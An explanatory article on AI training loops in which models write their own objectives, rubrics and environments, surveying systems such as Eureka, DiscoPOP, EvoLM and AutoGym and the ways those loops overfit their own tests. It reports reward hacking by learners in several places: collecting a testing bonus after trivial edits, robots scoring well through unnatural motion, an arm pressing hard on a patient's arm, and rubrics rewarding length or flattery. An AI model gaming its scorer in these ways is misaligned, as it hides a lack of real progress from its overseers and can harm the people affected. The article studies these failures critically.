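# AI systems that write their own training objectives and environments, and how they overfit their own tests

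## What does it mean for an AI system to write its own training and tests?

Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it so that its outputs score better on some measure. People have usually chosen the measure, gathered the practice material and written the tests, but researchers now hand parts of that work to models. In the fullest version, one model proposes what to train for, another writes the tasks, and a diagnostic program searches the results for weaknesses, which shape the next round. Repeated rounds form an *improvement loop*. Some loops aim to improve capabilities, such as programming. Others aim to improve alignment, or getting a model to behave as its developers intend, and in some of these, AI agents also take over the alignment researcher's job. These loops can provide plentiful practice on whatever the model currently gets wrong, but the model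 may improve on the loop's own tests and hardly at all on the work those tests are meant to represent.

### One loop, two rounds

Suppose a team wants to train a small language model, the *learner*, to get better at repairing faulty computer programs. In round one, another model, the *environment generator*, writes a hundred short programs, plants a bug in each, and adds hidden tests that a correct repair will pass. Each buggy program, packaged with its tests, is an *environment*, meaning software that shows the learner a situation, accepts its actions and reports whether it succeeded. The learner attempts each repair eight times and succeeds in 40 per cent of the 800 attempts. The *objective*, the quantity that training pushes up or down, is one point if the hidden tests pass and zero if they fail. Training then makes the learner more likely to repeat the moves it made in successful attempts.

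A *diagnostic tool*, a system that searches a model for failures and describes them, now goes through the 800 records. It finds that the learner submitted most of its repairs without running the program, and that all eight attempts failed on 35 of the 100 tasks. An *objective proposer*, a model that writes or changes the objective, receives the first finding and adds a bonus of 0.1 points for running the program after an edit. The environment generator receives the list of 35 tasks and replaces them with easier variants.

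In round two the learner trains on the new tasks under the new objective, and its success rate rises to 60 per cent. The learner may have improved, but the generator's new tasks are also easier, which may account for some of the 20-point gain. The learner has certainly learned to collect the bonus, since the diagnostic tool finds it running programs even after edits that change only a comment. This is a mild case of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task.

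The numbers here are invented, but published systems work in much the same way. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to computer use, coding and AlfWorld, a text game of household chores. In each AlfWorld training step, the learner attempts 16 tasks eight times each, and the game scores each attempt +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. A second, larger model judges every move three times, marking it +1 or −1 each time, and the reward for a move is the game's score plus the average of those marks. The second model is also trained, and is rewarded when its marks agree with that combined reward. A third model receives a summary of the second model's criticisms and rewrites tasks, making them harder if the learner wins more than 80 per cent of attempts and easier if it wins fewer than 20 per cent. The loop accepts a harder version only if the learner's success rate on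 it drops but stays above 20 per cent, and an easier one only if the rate rises but stays below 80 per cent. In one case the learner was winning every attempt but spending most of its moves looking for an object, so the third model replaced that object with one that appears less often.

Wang and colleagues introduced each change separately, so their results show roughly how much each one helped. On 134 AlfWorld tasks chosen to differ from the training tasks, the untrained learner succeeded 44.9 per cent of the time. Training it with a frozen scorer and frozen tasks raised that to 59.3 per cent. Training the scorer as well raised it to 61.8, and also letting the tasks adapt raised it to 63.6. Ordinary training therefore accounted for 14.4 of the 18.7 points gained, and the other two changes added 4.3.

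### Who fills the roles

A system doesn't need four separate models, and not every part has to change. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave diagnosis and objective-writing to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which studies each finished training run and proposes the next. People set up the workspace, the data and the benchmark, approve every training run before it starts, and confirm which versions to keep. For software repair, the loop ended up with a reward that nobody had written in advance: 1.0 for passing hidden tests, plus 0.1 for following instructions, 0.1 for searching the code before editing it and 0.15 for testing after an edit.

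*From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) merges the roles further. After each stage of training, the learner itself receives summaries of its behaviour, its failures and the environment's statistics, then proposes the environment's settings for the next stage.

Other designs keep most of the loop fixed. In each round, *SEAL* (2026) collects attempts, diagnoses them, updates the learner and then revises the interface between the learner and its tasks. The tools, task labels, rewards and scoring do not change. An *external anchor* is a signal that the loop cannot change, such as these task labels or the win and loss reports in AlfWorld. The number and location of a loop's external anchors matter much more than the number of models it contains.

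### The vocabulary of training

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a typical language model. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that already works, usually on narrower material. Both initial training and fine-tuning adjust the weights to lower a *loss*, which measures error, or to raise a *reward*, which measures success. In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries something, receives a reward and shifts towards whatever earned more reward. This requires a way to score the model's answers, but no one has to supply the ideal answer.

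Several of these loops use a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, and its arithmetic explains much of their design. The learner makes a group of attempts at one task. For each attempt the training program computes an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, and these advantages determine how the weights change. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the learner gets nothing from the task. This is why so many loops try to keep tasks at medium difficulty. It also explains the odd 0.15 in the *EvoTrainer* reward. An earlier version gave 0.1 for searching first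 and 0.1 for testing afterwards, so an attempt that did only one tied with an attempt that did only the other. Chen and colleagues report that such ties removed much of the signal, and the trainer model made the two bonuses unequal.

A *verifier* decides whether an attempt succeeded. It may be an answer key, or code that runs a program against tests. Where no such check exists, as with an essay, the verifier can be a language model that reads and grades the output, called an *LLM judge*. LLM judges can grade many more tasks than answer keys can, but they are easier to fool. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), describes one precaution from a system called ZeroGUI, in which the judge sees screenshots of what an agent did on a computer but not the agent's claim to have finished. The system counts a success only when repeated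 judgements are unanimous.

Data is split into three portions. The learner practises on *training* data. Developers, or the loop, compare versions on *validation* data and keep the better ones. A *held-out test* is one that no part of the loop has trained on, selected on or seen. Validation and held-out data are easy to confuse. Chen and colleagues trained their coding model on 11,897 problems and scored it on 175 others, which they call both held-out and validation in the same passage. The learner never practised on those 175, but the trainer model recommends versions based partly on validation scores, so the problems may still have influenced which version was kept.

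*Overfitting* means that a system's scores on the tests used in the loop improve more than the behaviour those tests are meant to measure. This can happen without cheating. When the best of many versions is chosen using one small test, some of the winner's lead will be luck. The related Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A score tracks skill well enough while people only observe it, but training to raise the score reinforces anything that raises it, whether or not skill improves.

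### Hillis's sorting networks

Tests that adapt to the thing being tested are older than language models. Danny Hillis, a computer scientist at Thinking Machines Corporation, tried to evolve sorting networks in simulation. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparators that must put any input in order. Each comparator compares the numbers at two positions in a row and swaps them if they are out of order. Fewer comparators are better. For 16 inputs, the record fell from 65 comparators in 1962 to 60 in 1969, when Green found the network that was still the best known two decades later.

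Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, began with a population of 65,536 candidate networks. The program scored each by the share of sample inputs that it sorted correctly, let the better half breed, added mutations and repeated this for up to 5,000 generations. The best result had 65 comparators, no better than the 1962 design. Hillis saw two causes. First, once a decent network had spread through the population, its descendants had to get worse before they could improve. Second, after a few generations almost every surviving network passed almost every test, so the scores no longer separated good networks from slightly better ones.

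Hillis addressed this by adding a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test inputs, and it scored a point for each input that the network at the same spot on a grid failed to sort. High-scoring parasites survived, as did networks that passed their tests. When one flawed design became common, parasites that exposed its flaw multiplied, and the design lost its advantage. This process, in which two or more parts of a loop adapt to each other, is called *co-evolution*. The best network from these runs had 61 comparators, four fewer than the best without parasites and one more than Green's.

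The comparison is less controlled than it looks. Hillis reports the best network of each kind, not the spread over many runs. The parasite runs needed fewer tests per generation and could go on for tens of thousands of generations, which gave their networks longer to improve. All the populations also started with 32 comparators copied from known good networks. Hillis had tried varying the tests over time and from place to place without evolving them, but he gives no figures for those runs, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from evolving the tests against the networks and how much came from varying them.

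A finite set of tests can establish whether a given network sorts. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any input, so a complete check for 16 inputs takes 2^16, or 65,536, tests. Neither population could alter that check. The parasites could choose which inputs to pose, but they could not change the correct order.

Later programs such as POET and PAIRED applied the idea to machine learning by generating obstacle courses and mazes for learning agents. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the programs that must solve them. The environment writer is instructed to minimise the score of a weighted mixture of the current solvers, with the requirement that a layout counts only if a check confirms that it is solvable. Hillis didn't need this requirement because any row of numbers can be sorted, but a maze with no way out would defeat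 every solver and teach them nothing.

### More data, adaptive tasks and self-set standards

Discussions of self-training tend to conflate three practices with quite different risks. The least risky is generating more training data. For example, a model writes ten thousand extra arithmetic problems, a calculator supplies the answers, and the learner practises on them. The problems may be dull or repetitive, but the learner is still evaluated on the same test as before.

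A generator can go further and adapt its tasks to the learner's current performance. In *GenEnv* (2025), the generator receives its own reward, which is higher when the learner's success rate on its tasks is close to a chosen target, and training gives more weight to the tasks that achieved this. Such tasks can be excellent for practice but useless for measuring progress. If the target is one half and the generator always meets it, the learner will pass half its tasks in the first round and half in the hundredth, however much it has improved.

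An evaluation is *self-generated* only if a model inside the loop determines what counts as success, or if tests written inside the loop determine which version is better. The survey by Yang and colleagues gives the example of Self-Rewarding Language Models, where one model writes several answers, scores them, and is trained to prefer the higher-scoring answers over the lower-scoring ones. Hillis's parasites also fit this definition because they determined which networks bred, but the exhaustive check outside the loop could catch any mistake.

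In practice, adaptive tasks become self-set standards whenever the model that writes a task also writes its answer key. In the coding version of *RLAnything*, one model writes both a new problem and the tests used to grade solutions to it. Wang and colleagues had a much stronger model try the accepted problems 16 times each, and it solved 94.2 per cent of them at least once. This is good evidence that the problems are solvable, but weaker evidence that the tests match the problem descriptions, because a solver can also pass carelessly written tests.

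Letting a model judge success can also work. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the learner only on the second model's scores, and the learner did better than when it trained only on the verdicts of human-written evaluation scripts. But the second model had already trained on real outcomes, so the learner still depended indirectly on an external signal.

Yang and colleagues sort these approaches into five levels by what people must still supply during learning. At the first level, a person provides an answer or judgement for every training example. The second uses reusable judges built on human criteria, the third uses rewards that need no human evaluation, and the fourth uses tasks and environments that change during learning without continued human design. At the fifth, feedback, tasks and learner all adapt together, and people provide only the overall intent, the safety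 constraints and independent oversight. The levels do not measure how well a system learns. Yang and colleagues warn that near the top level, the parts may adapt to one another while performance by independent criteria stalls or falls. In another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), Wu, Xu and colleagues likewise find that systems can retain useful changes, but that repeated optimisation alone does not establish that a system is getting better at improving itself. Any loop of this kind can produce a rising score, which raises the question of when that score reflects improvement outside the loop.

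## How can a model propose a training objective?

It is hard to tell whether a training objective will work just by reading it. Systems that propose objectives therefore train a learner on each proposal, score the learner on some other measure, and use the scores to pick and improve the next proposals. A model can write three kinds of objective this way. A *reward function* scores what the learner does on one task. A *loss function*, or a broader *update rule*, determines how training turns the results of any task into changes in the weights. A *rubric* is a list of criteria that an LLM judge uses to grade written answers.

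### The outer loop and the inner loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, state the problem for rewards in a form that also fits losses and rubrics:

- Inner loop: A(R) is the learner that results from training on objective R.
- Outer loop: R* = argmax over R of F(A(R)), meaning the objective whose trained learner scores highest on F.

F is the outer test. For a robot arm that has to pick up a cube, F might be the share of attempts that end with the arm holding the cube at the right height for two seconds. Training on F directly tends to fail because an untrained arm scores zero every time, so its better attempts score no higher than its worse ones. A useful R gives partial credit for moving the gripper towards the cube, touching it and lifting it.

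The outer loop compares objectives only by their scores on F. Suppose one reward produces an arm that succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts and moves gently, while another produces an arm that succeeds in 91 per cent but slams into the table. The search keeps the second. It can accept any loss in what F doesn't measure in exchange for a gain in F, however small. The winner of a large search also scores well on F partly by luck, so it matters whether a study also tested it on something that wasn't used to select it.

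### Rewards for a single task

Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a short description of a robot task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. GPT-4 returned 16 reward functions written in Python. The system trained a learner on each, scored the learners with the task's fitness function, and put the best reward back into the prompt with a request for 16 improved versions. Each run had five rounds, and each task got five runs, for a total of 400 candidate rewards per task.

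A score alone doesn't show why a reward worked, so each reward function also had to report its terms separately. GPT-4 received the value of every term at intervals during training, along with F. In one example, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target angle. An early version added the distance between fingertip and object to the reward, which rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away. Revisions replaced this with a term that grows as the fingers get closer, sharpened the rotation term, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

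These rewards matched or beat the ones written by the tasks' designers on 24 of 29 tasks, which covered ten simulated robots. People had tuned the training settings to suit the human-written rewards, and this favoured the designers. However, *Eureka* used F both to guide the search and to produce the published scores, which favoured its own rewards. Ma and colleagues trained five new learners on each final reward. This reduces the effect of luck in any single run, but a reward that exploited a gap in F would have kept its advantage.

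Later systems have changed nearly every step. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, rebuilds 14 methods inside one program. Among them, CARD trains on a new reward only if that reward scores stored successes above stored failures. REvolve keeps several populations of rewards instead of a single winner. LIMEN rewrites the robot's observations as well as its reward. In RDA, a model that can interpret images uses frames from each attempt to rate how fully the robot did the task, so the search doesn't rely on the benchmark score. *EvoNav* (2026), a robot navigation system that isn't among the 14, gives the model proposing rewards several metrics for each candidate, so less goes unmeasured.

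Most of this ingenuity made little difference when the Edinburgh and Anthropic team ran six of the systems with the same proposer, Claude Opus 5, and nearly all of them with the same training budget. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and none of the others consistently beat the rest. The team also tested 30 design choices one at a time, and only four clearly helped. These were simple ones, such as summarising the feedback and keeping the version of the learner from the point in training when its own reward peaked.

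A reward can be good to learn from even if it is quite unlike the quantity people want to raise. The searches worked without rediscovering the benchmark's own reward, which the proposer never saw. On ten manipulation tasks, the team measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of system and task and rose in 10, and it had almost no correlation with the learner's score.

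The team built ERA-U by adding five simple choices to RDA. It ranked second of eight overall, although its searches never used the benchmark score. The team had picked those five choices by watching benchmark scores on four tasks, but the ranking stayed the same when they excluded those tasks. This is reasonably good evidence that a search can work well without using the score later used to judge it.

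However, the benchmark score was itself a flawed outer test. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated whether the robot had done the task and whether it had done it naturally. Their ratings of success correlated well with the benchmark on simple arm movements (0.78) but poorly on tasks that assist a patient (0.36) and on humanoid robots (0.26). On walking and crawling, 9 of 67 learners earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The team then wrote two programs by hand that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much. In another task, a robot arm that scratched a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. An image-reading judge would probably have missed this too, since force is hard to see on video.

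A few clear cases are enough to show that such behaviour can occur even with a high score, but two raters are too few to measure how common it is.

### Losses and update rules

A better loss function could improve training on many tasks, while a reward function is useful for only one. A search that finds a better loss is therefore more useful, but there are also more ways for its results to be misleading.

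Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, looked for a loss to use in *preference optimisation*. This kind of training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. A single number, ρ, tracks the learner's progress on each pair:

ρ = log(p(chosen) ÷ p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) ÷ p₀(rejected))

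Here p is the probability the learner gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. So ρ starts at zero and rises as the learner shifts towards the chosen answer. The search began from known losses, chiefly direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

DPO loss = log(1 + exp(−βρ))

GPT-4 received several known losses as code, with their scores, and wrote a new one. If the code failed some basic checks, GPT-4 got the error message and tried again. The system then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with the new loss, keeping the constant β at 0.05 throughout the search. It scored the model on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten. It then added the score to the prompt and repeated the cycle for about 100 losses. *Eureka* showed its proposer which terms of a reward were effective, but here GPT-4 got only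 one number per loss.

Lu and colleagues singled out a loss that they named DiscoPOP, which blends DPO with an exponential loss:

DiscoPOP loss = (1 − s) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + s · exp(−βρ)

s = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−βρ/τ)), with τ = 0.05

The slopes of the two formulas show the effect most clearly. The table lists how strongly each loss pushes ρ, in multiples of β. A positive value means a push towards the chosen answer.

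| ρ | State of the pair | DPO | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | learner strongly favours the rejected answer | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| −10 | learner favours the rejected answer | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0 | undecided | 0.50 | −0.78 |
| 10 | learner favours the chosen answer | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 40 | learner strongly favours the chosen answer | 0.12 | 0.14 |

When the learner is confidently wrong about a pair, s is close to zero and DiscoPOP's loss matches DPO's. The push levels off at β, so a few mislabelled pairs can't dominate training. At ρ = −40, a purely exponential loss would push with a strength of 7.4β. When the learner is right about a pair, the exponential term takes over and keeps pushing after DPO's push has started to weaken. When the learner is unsure, between about ρ = −2.4 and ρ = 1.4, DiscoPOP pushes towards the *rejected* answer, and every pair starts in this range.

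Lu and colleagues noticed this bump and suggest it may help by adding randomness or by acting as a kind of curriculum. It may also trap the learner. By the formula, the zone is five times as wide at β = 0.01 as at β = 0.05, and at the lower setting a learner trained to write positive film reviews got stuck writing mostly negative ones. At β of 2.5 and above, training broke down altogether. The search used only β = 0.05, so its MT-Bench scores could not have revealed either problem.

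MT-Bench was also a poor guide to which loss was best. The top loss, DBAQL, scored 7.98 against 7.89 for DPO, but another model trained with DPO scored 7.81, so the two DPO models differed by nearly as much as DBAQL's lead. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which was not used in the search, DBAQL scored below DPO on all four measures. DiscoPOP had come sixth on MT-Bench among the seven discovered losses that Lu and colleagues list, yet on AlpacaEval it won 13.2 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, against 11.2 for DPO. AlpacaEval is an outside check on the search, but not a fully independent one, because Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP from the seven partly for its results on the held-out tasks, and GPT-4 graded both tests. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) separates search from use further by finding its loss on simulated robot tasks and then applying it to language models.

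By 2026, agents were running longer research cycles. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from GRPO and had agents built on Gemini 3 Pro devise 63 variants of it. For each new variant, an agent picks an earlier one, proposes several changes to it and ranks them. The system turns the best proposal into code, checks the code against the proposal, trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5,000 maths problems and scores it on six maths benchmarks. An agent then studies the training curves and scores and writes a diagnosis, which goes into an archive for use in later proposals.

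The best variant computes GRPO's statistics only over answers in the required format. Suppose that out of eight answers, one is right and gets a reward of 1, three are wrong but well formatted and get 0, and four are badly formatted and get −1. The average reward is −0.375, so plain GRPO gives the three well-formatted wrong answers a positive advantage and makes them more likely. Over the four well-formatted answers alone, the average is 0.25 (the variant also applies some smoothing), so those wrong answers get a negative advantage.

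Its other advertised ingredient, "analytic-variance scaling", divides by the square root of the average squared reward minus the squared average reward. Apart from a lower limit, this is the standard deviation that GRPO already uses, written another way. The proposal that introduced it also tightened the format penalty and weakened a term that encourages varied answers, and Xia and colleagues advise reading the gain as the combined effect of all these changes.

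The weighted average over the six benchmarks rose from 47.8 to 52.5. About 70 per cent of that gain came from AIME 2025, a 30-question contest, where the number of questions the learner solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 8 to 13. The learner did not practise on these problems, and Xia and colleagues describe the results as held-out. But the same weighted average was used to choose which variants to build on and to rank the 64 algorithms at the end. With that much selection on so few questions, some of the improvement is probably luck.

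The search kept some low-scoring variants, which was sensible. One ancestor of the winner scored 44.2, below plain GRPO, and in 11 of 21 rounds the variant that led to the best descendant wasn't the highest scorer of those selected. The team could also steer the search by adding criteria to the outer test. When they asked for shorter answers as well as accuracy, the best of ten variants cut the average length by 29 per cent and still scored 51.7. Another variant designed to shorten answers made them a third longer and lost 20 points.

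*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) widens the search to complete update rules. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (2026) tries to make the testing stricter by dividing its discovery tasks into a training set and a test set and reporting the results separately.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, achieved the cleanest separation of search and test, without using a language model as proposer. Their *Nature* paper describes DiscoRL, a reinforcement-learning rule in which a neural network computes the loss. The network starts out random. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns from the loss the network produces. The system then estimates how changing the network would have changed the agents' performance and adjusts it in the direction that helps. This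 feedback provides much more information than a score because it gives a direction of change for every number in the network. The agents also make extra predictions whose meaning nobody specified. After discovery, these were found to contain information about coming events, such as large rewards.

Oh and colleagues discovered a first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They froze it and used it to train new agents on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games that the search had not used. They then added those collections to the search to produce a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that more numerous and varied discovery environments produced better rules. The Atari results come from the search's own environments, as do Disco103's results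 on ProcGen and DMLab-30. The other results come from games that the search had not used and that look and play differently from Atari, which is a much harder test than new questions of a familiar kind. The drawback is that a neural network is harder to inspect than the DiscoPOP formula, where a little algebra reveals the backward push.

### Rubrics that train alongside the learner

Advice and explanations have no answer key, so an LLM judge needs criteria for grading them. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a new rubric for each question. The same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, also writes the answers, and a frozen judge about a fifth of its size grades them.

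Training switches between the two jobs every 50 steps. In the answering phase, the model writes a rubric and eight answers to each question, the judge scores every answer from 0 to 1 against the rubric, and GRPO updates the weights. In the rubric phase, the model writes several rubrics for a question that comes with two answers, one presumed better than the other. Each rubric earns:

rubric reward = 0.7 × (judge's score for the better answer − judge's score for the worse answer) + 0.3 × (1 if the format is valid, otherwise 0)

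These pairs of better and worse answers need no human labels. The main method treats a current answer as the better one and an answer from 20 to 100 training steps earlier as the worse one. In a second method, the model guesses which question a good answer was addressing, then answers the guessed question, and this new answer counts as the worse one. In a third, the model sees a rubric when it writes the better answer but not when it writes the worse one.

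The rubrics became more concrete with training. In one maths example, the rubric put 80 per cent of the weight on whether the answer gave a maximum area of 144. A small judge can check for a number more reliably than it can follow a proof. But the same model writes the rubric and answers the question, so if it makes the same mistake in both, the judge will reward the wrong answer.

Li and colleagues compared this joint training with a sequential version, in which they finished training the rubric writer before training the learner. They evaluated the rubrics on RewardBench 2, a fixed test of whether a scorer ranks good answers above bad ones. They evaluated the learners on twelve benchmarks of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills.

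| Source of the learner's reward | RewardBench 2 | Learner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, with guessed-question pairs | 47.2 | 68.0 |
| Sequential, with rubric-in-view pairs | 46.0 | 68.3 |
| Joint training | 46.0 | 69.3 |
| Skywork-RM-V2, a reward model without rubrics | 86.4 | 59.7 |

The rubrics that did best on the fixed test did not produce the best learner. That test, RewardBench 2, measures whether a rubric separates good answers from bad ones in a collection that never changes. In GRPO, a rubric has to separate eight answers by the current learner to the same question. Suppose one criterion is whether a program handles empty input. Early in training, three of the eight programs do, so the criterion helps separate them. Two hundred steps later all eight do, and the criterion no longer affects their advantages, though it would still separate good programs from bad ones on the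 fixed test. In joint training, the rubric writer stops earning reward for a criterion that no longer separates recent answers from slightly older ones, so it has to find another difference.

Li and colleagues see overoptimisation as a further cause of Skywork's poor result. Skywork was far more accurate than any rubric on the fixed test, but 500 steps of training give a learner many chances to find answers that a fixed scorer overrates.

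The evidence for joint training itself is weaker. It beats the better sequential version by one point, and that lead comes entirely from two of the twelve benchmarks, HumanEval+ for coding and AlpacaEval for open-ended answers. Switching every 2 steps instead of 50 lowered the average to 67.9. Using all three kinds of pairs together raised the rubric score to 49.3 but lowered the learner's average to 67.8, below both sequential versions. None of the twelve benchmarks was used in a reward, but the reported settings have the highest average among the switching intervals and pair types that Li and colleagues tried. If they chose the settings for that reason, selection explains part of the one-point lead.

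The rubric writer's own outer test is less independent, because it relies on the assumption that later answers are better. If answers merely grow longer or more flattering during training, the later ones still count as better, and rubrics earn reward by favouring length or flattery. An outside comparison on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with expert-written rubrics, gives some reassurance. The trained rubrics ranked pairs of answers the same way as the experts' rubrics 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for rubrics written by GPT-4.1 and 50 per cent for guessing.

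## How does a model write an environment, and who checks it?

A learner needs tasks to practice on as well as an objective that scores what it does. Language models now write these tasks as complete programs, which cost between a few cents and about ten dollars each. The program must run, though that is rarely the hardest requirement to meet. The task must also be possible, its instructions must be accurate, and its verifier must accept every correct solution and reject all others.

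### An environment as code

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Duels*, define a text environment by two functions and a limit:

- reset(s) = (x₀, o₀) starts an instance. The seed s is a number that fixes its details, x₀ is the hidden state, and o₀ is the text that the learner sees first.
- step(xₜ, aₜ) = (xₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁, dₜ₊₁) applies the learner's action aₜ. It returns the new hidden state, the next observation, a reward, and a flag d that equals 1 when the attempt is over.
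- T is the action budget, the largest number of actions the learner may take.

An attempt succeeds if it ends within T actions with a positive reward. The learner never sees the hidden state, so it has to act on its observations so far.

In a game of guessing a number from 1 to 100, the hidden state is the number, an action is a guess, and the observation is "too high" or "too low". A learner that halves the range each time always wins with seven guesses (T = 7), but no strategy guarantees a win with six (T = 6), because six guesses can cover at most 63 numbers. The code runs equally well in both cases, so running it isn't enough to detect that the six-guess version is unfair.

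The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general definition, in which the same action in the same state can have different results. Jin and colleagues rule out this randomness so that every learner can attempt the same instance and anyone can replay a recorded win.

### One environment from plan to verifier

In *AutoGym*, Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026) follow one task through every stage of a system they built at Amazon. A model first writes a plan, inventing a manufacturer and its metals buyer, Marcus, who asks whether the firm's APAC (Asia-Pacific) vendors are "actually hitting the mark this quarter". The plan sets out the steps to the answer: take the quarter's deliveries from Asia-Pacific metals suppliers, calculate the share that arrived on time, and compare it with the required share in a table of company policies.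 The plan also includes traps: eight deliveries carry the Asia-Pacific label but now belong to another region, twelve use a retired label for metals, and one policy sets a threshold of 85 per cent for a different measure.

Next, the system builds the environment, which consists of a delivery log with 800 rows, a policy table with 200 rows, and tools for listing the tables and running code on them. It then computes the answer key by carrying out the planned steps on the finished tables. Of 96 relevant deliveries, 78 arrived on time, which is 81.25 per cent, so the vendors fall short of the required 90 per cent. Computing the key this way avoids relying on a figure the model proposed before the tables existed.

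The verifier checks that the solver's rate is within one percentage point of 81.25 per cent, and that it found the right threshold and drew the right conclusion. These checks alone would be too weak. Suppose a solver wrongly includes the eight relabelled deliveries, and six or seven of them were on time, about the expected proportion. Its rate would be 80.8 or 81.7 per cent, which is within the tolerance, and its conclusion would be the same. AutoGym therefore also checks that the solver excluded those records.

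The verifier may also be too strict. The question never mentions metals, and the solvers in the experiments saw only the question and the environment. Unless something in the environment identifies Marcus as the metals buyer, a solver that reports on all Asia-Pacific vendors fails despite reading the question sensibly. AutoGym has a validation step meant to catch tasks with a second defensible answer, but this example evidently passed it.

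### Cheap environments and their checks

In *AutoEnv*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to generate environments with very different rules, starting from 100 themes. A model expands each theme into a description and then a structured design file. Coding agents turn the design into a program, run it and fix the errors. The program has separate parts for the rules, what the learner can see, and how that is shown as text or images, so each can change without the others.

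The environment then goes through three checks. First, a simple agent plays it briefly to expose crashes. Second, a level generator produces instances, and a validator written for that environment checks basic properties, such as whether the goal is reachable. Third, a weaker and a stronger model both play it. If the weaker one consistently scores higher, the system discards the environment, because its rewards probably don't depend on skill.

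Ninety of the 100 environments ran properly, 87 could also produce valid levels, and 65 passed the comparison between models. The largest group of failures, 22 environments, worked as software but had unreliable rewards. The system cost an average of $4.12 per theme to run, or about $6.30 for each environment that passed. Of the environments built from themes that people had first reviewed and edited, 80 per cent passed, compared with 60 per cent of those built from themes that a model wrote alone.

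Zhang and colleagues chose 36 of the surviving environments and had seven models play them. o3 scored 48.7 per cent of the estimated maximum reward, GPT-5 46.8, Claude Sonnet 4 40.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash 39.4, DeepSeek-V3.1 34.0, Kimi K2 31.5 and GPT-4o-mini 12.0. Some of this spread comes from the filter, which used GPT-4o-mini as its weaker model and DeepSeek-V3.1 as its stronger one, and removed environments on which GPT-4o-mini did better. The generated code estimates the maximum reward, and agents occasionally exceeded that estimate.

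*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) brought the cost down to $80 for 1,040 environments, in which agents use simulated services such as email. The grader relies on the server's record of what an agent did, so an agent gets no credit for claiming to have sent a message when it didn't. Other safeguards are weaker. A single call to a language model decides whether a task is feasible, and an LLM judge can contribute up to 55 per cent of a score. That cap is meant to keep the majority of every score deterministic, but it is high enough for the judge to outweigh everything else.

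### Nine models write for one another

*Environment Duels* tests how well models write and solve environments. Nine frontier models each wrote ten environments, two in each of five areas: symbolic reasoning, planning, causal diagnosis, adversarial strategy and dynamic control. Each environment came with a hint. The goal was to write environments that capable solvers would fail without the hint and pass with it.

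DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, wrote *Bay 12 Coolant Loop*, in which the player has to diagnose a damaged cooling system before the coolant runs out. A worn pump and a leaking valve produce nearly the same readings, the temperature probe may be wrong, and there are too few repair kits to replace every suspect part. A good player checks the probe first and then runs a test that distinguishes the two faults.

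Every author went through the same stages. It wrote a plan, the hint, and a private account of how a player with the hint could win within 24 actions. In a separate call, it turned the plan into a single Python class. A program then reset the environment on two seeds and tried a few actions to check that the outputs had the right form. Finally, the author reviewed its own work in a fresh session. An environment that failed to run went back to the coding stage, and one that failed review went back to planning.

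All nine models, including the one that wrote it, attempted each environment on the same four seeds, with and without the hint. Only the hint differed between the two conditions, so the difference in success rate, which Jin and colleagues call *hint lift*, measures its effect. Each model then received statistics on the results for its own environment and three pairs of full attempts. It could revise the environment, the hint or both, but had to keep the same task and instances. All the models then played again, for a total of 12,960 episodes.

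| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the hint | 84.9% | 78.5% |
| Success with the hint | 91.2% | 91.9% |
| Hint lift | 6.3 points | 13.4 points |

One revision doubled the hint lift, almost entirely by making the environments harder for players without the hint. Those players still won nearly four times in five, so the environments remained far from the goal. The experiment can't show whether further revisions would have kept helping, because there was only one.

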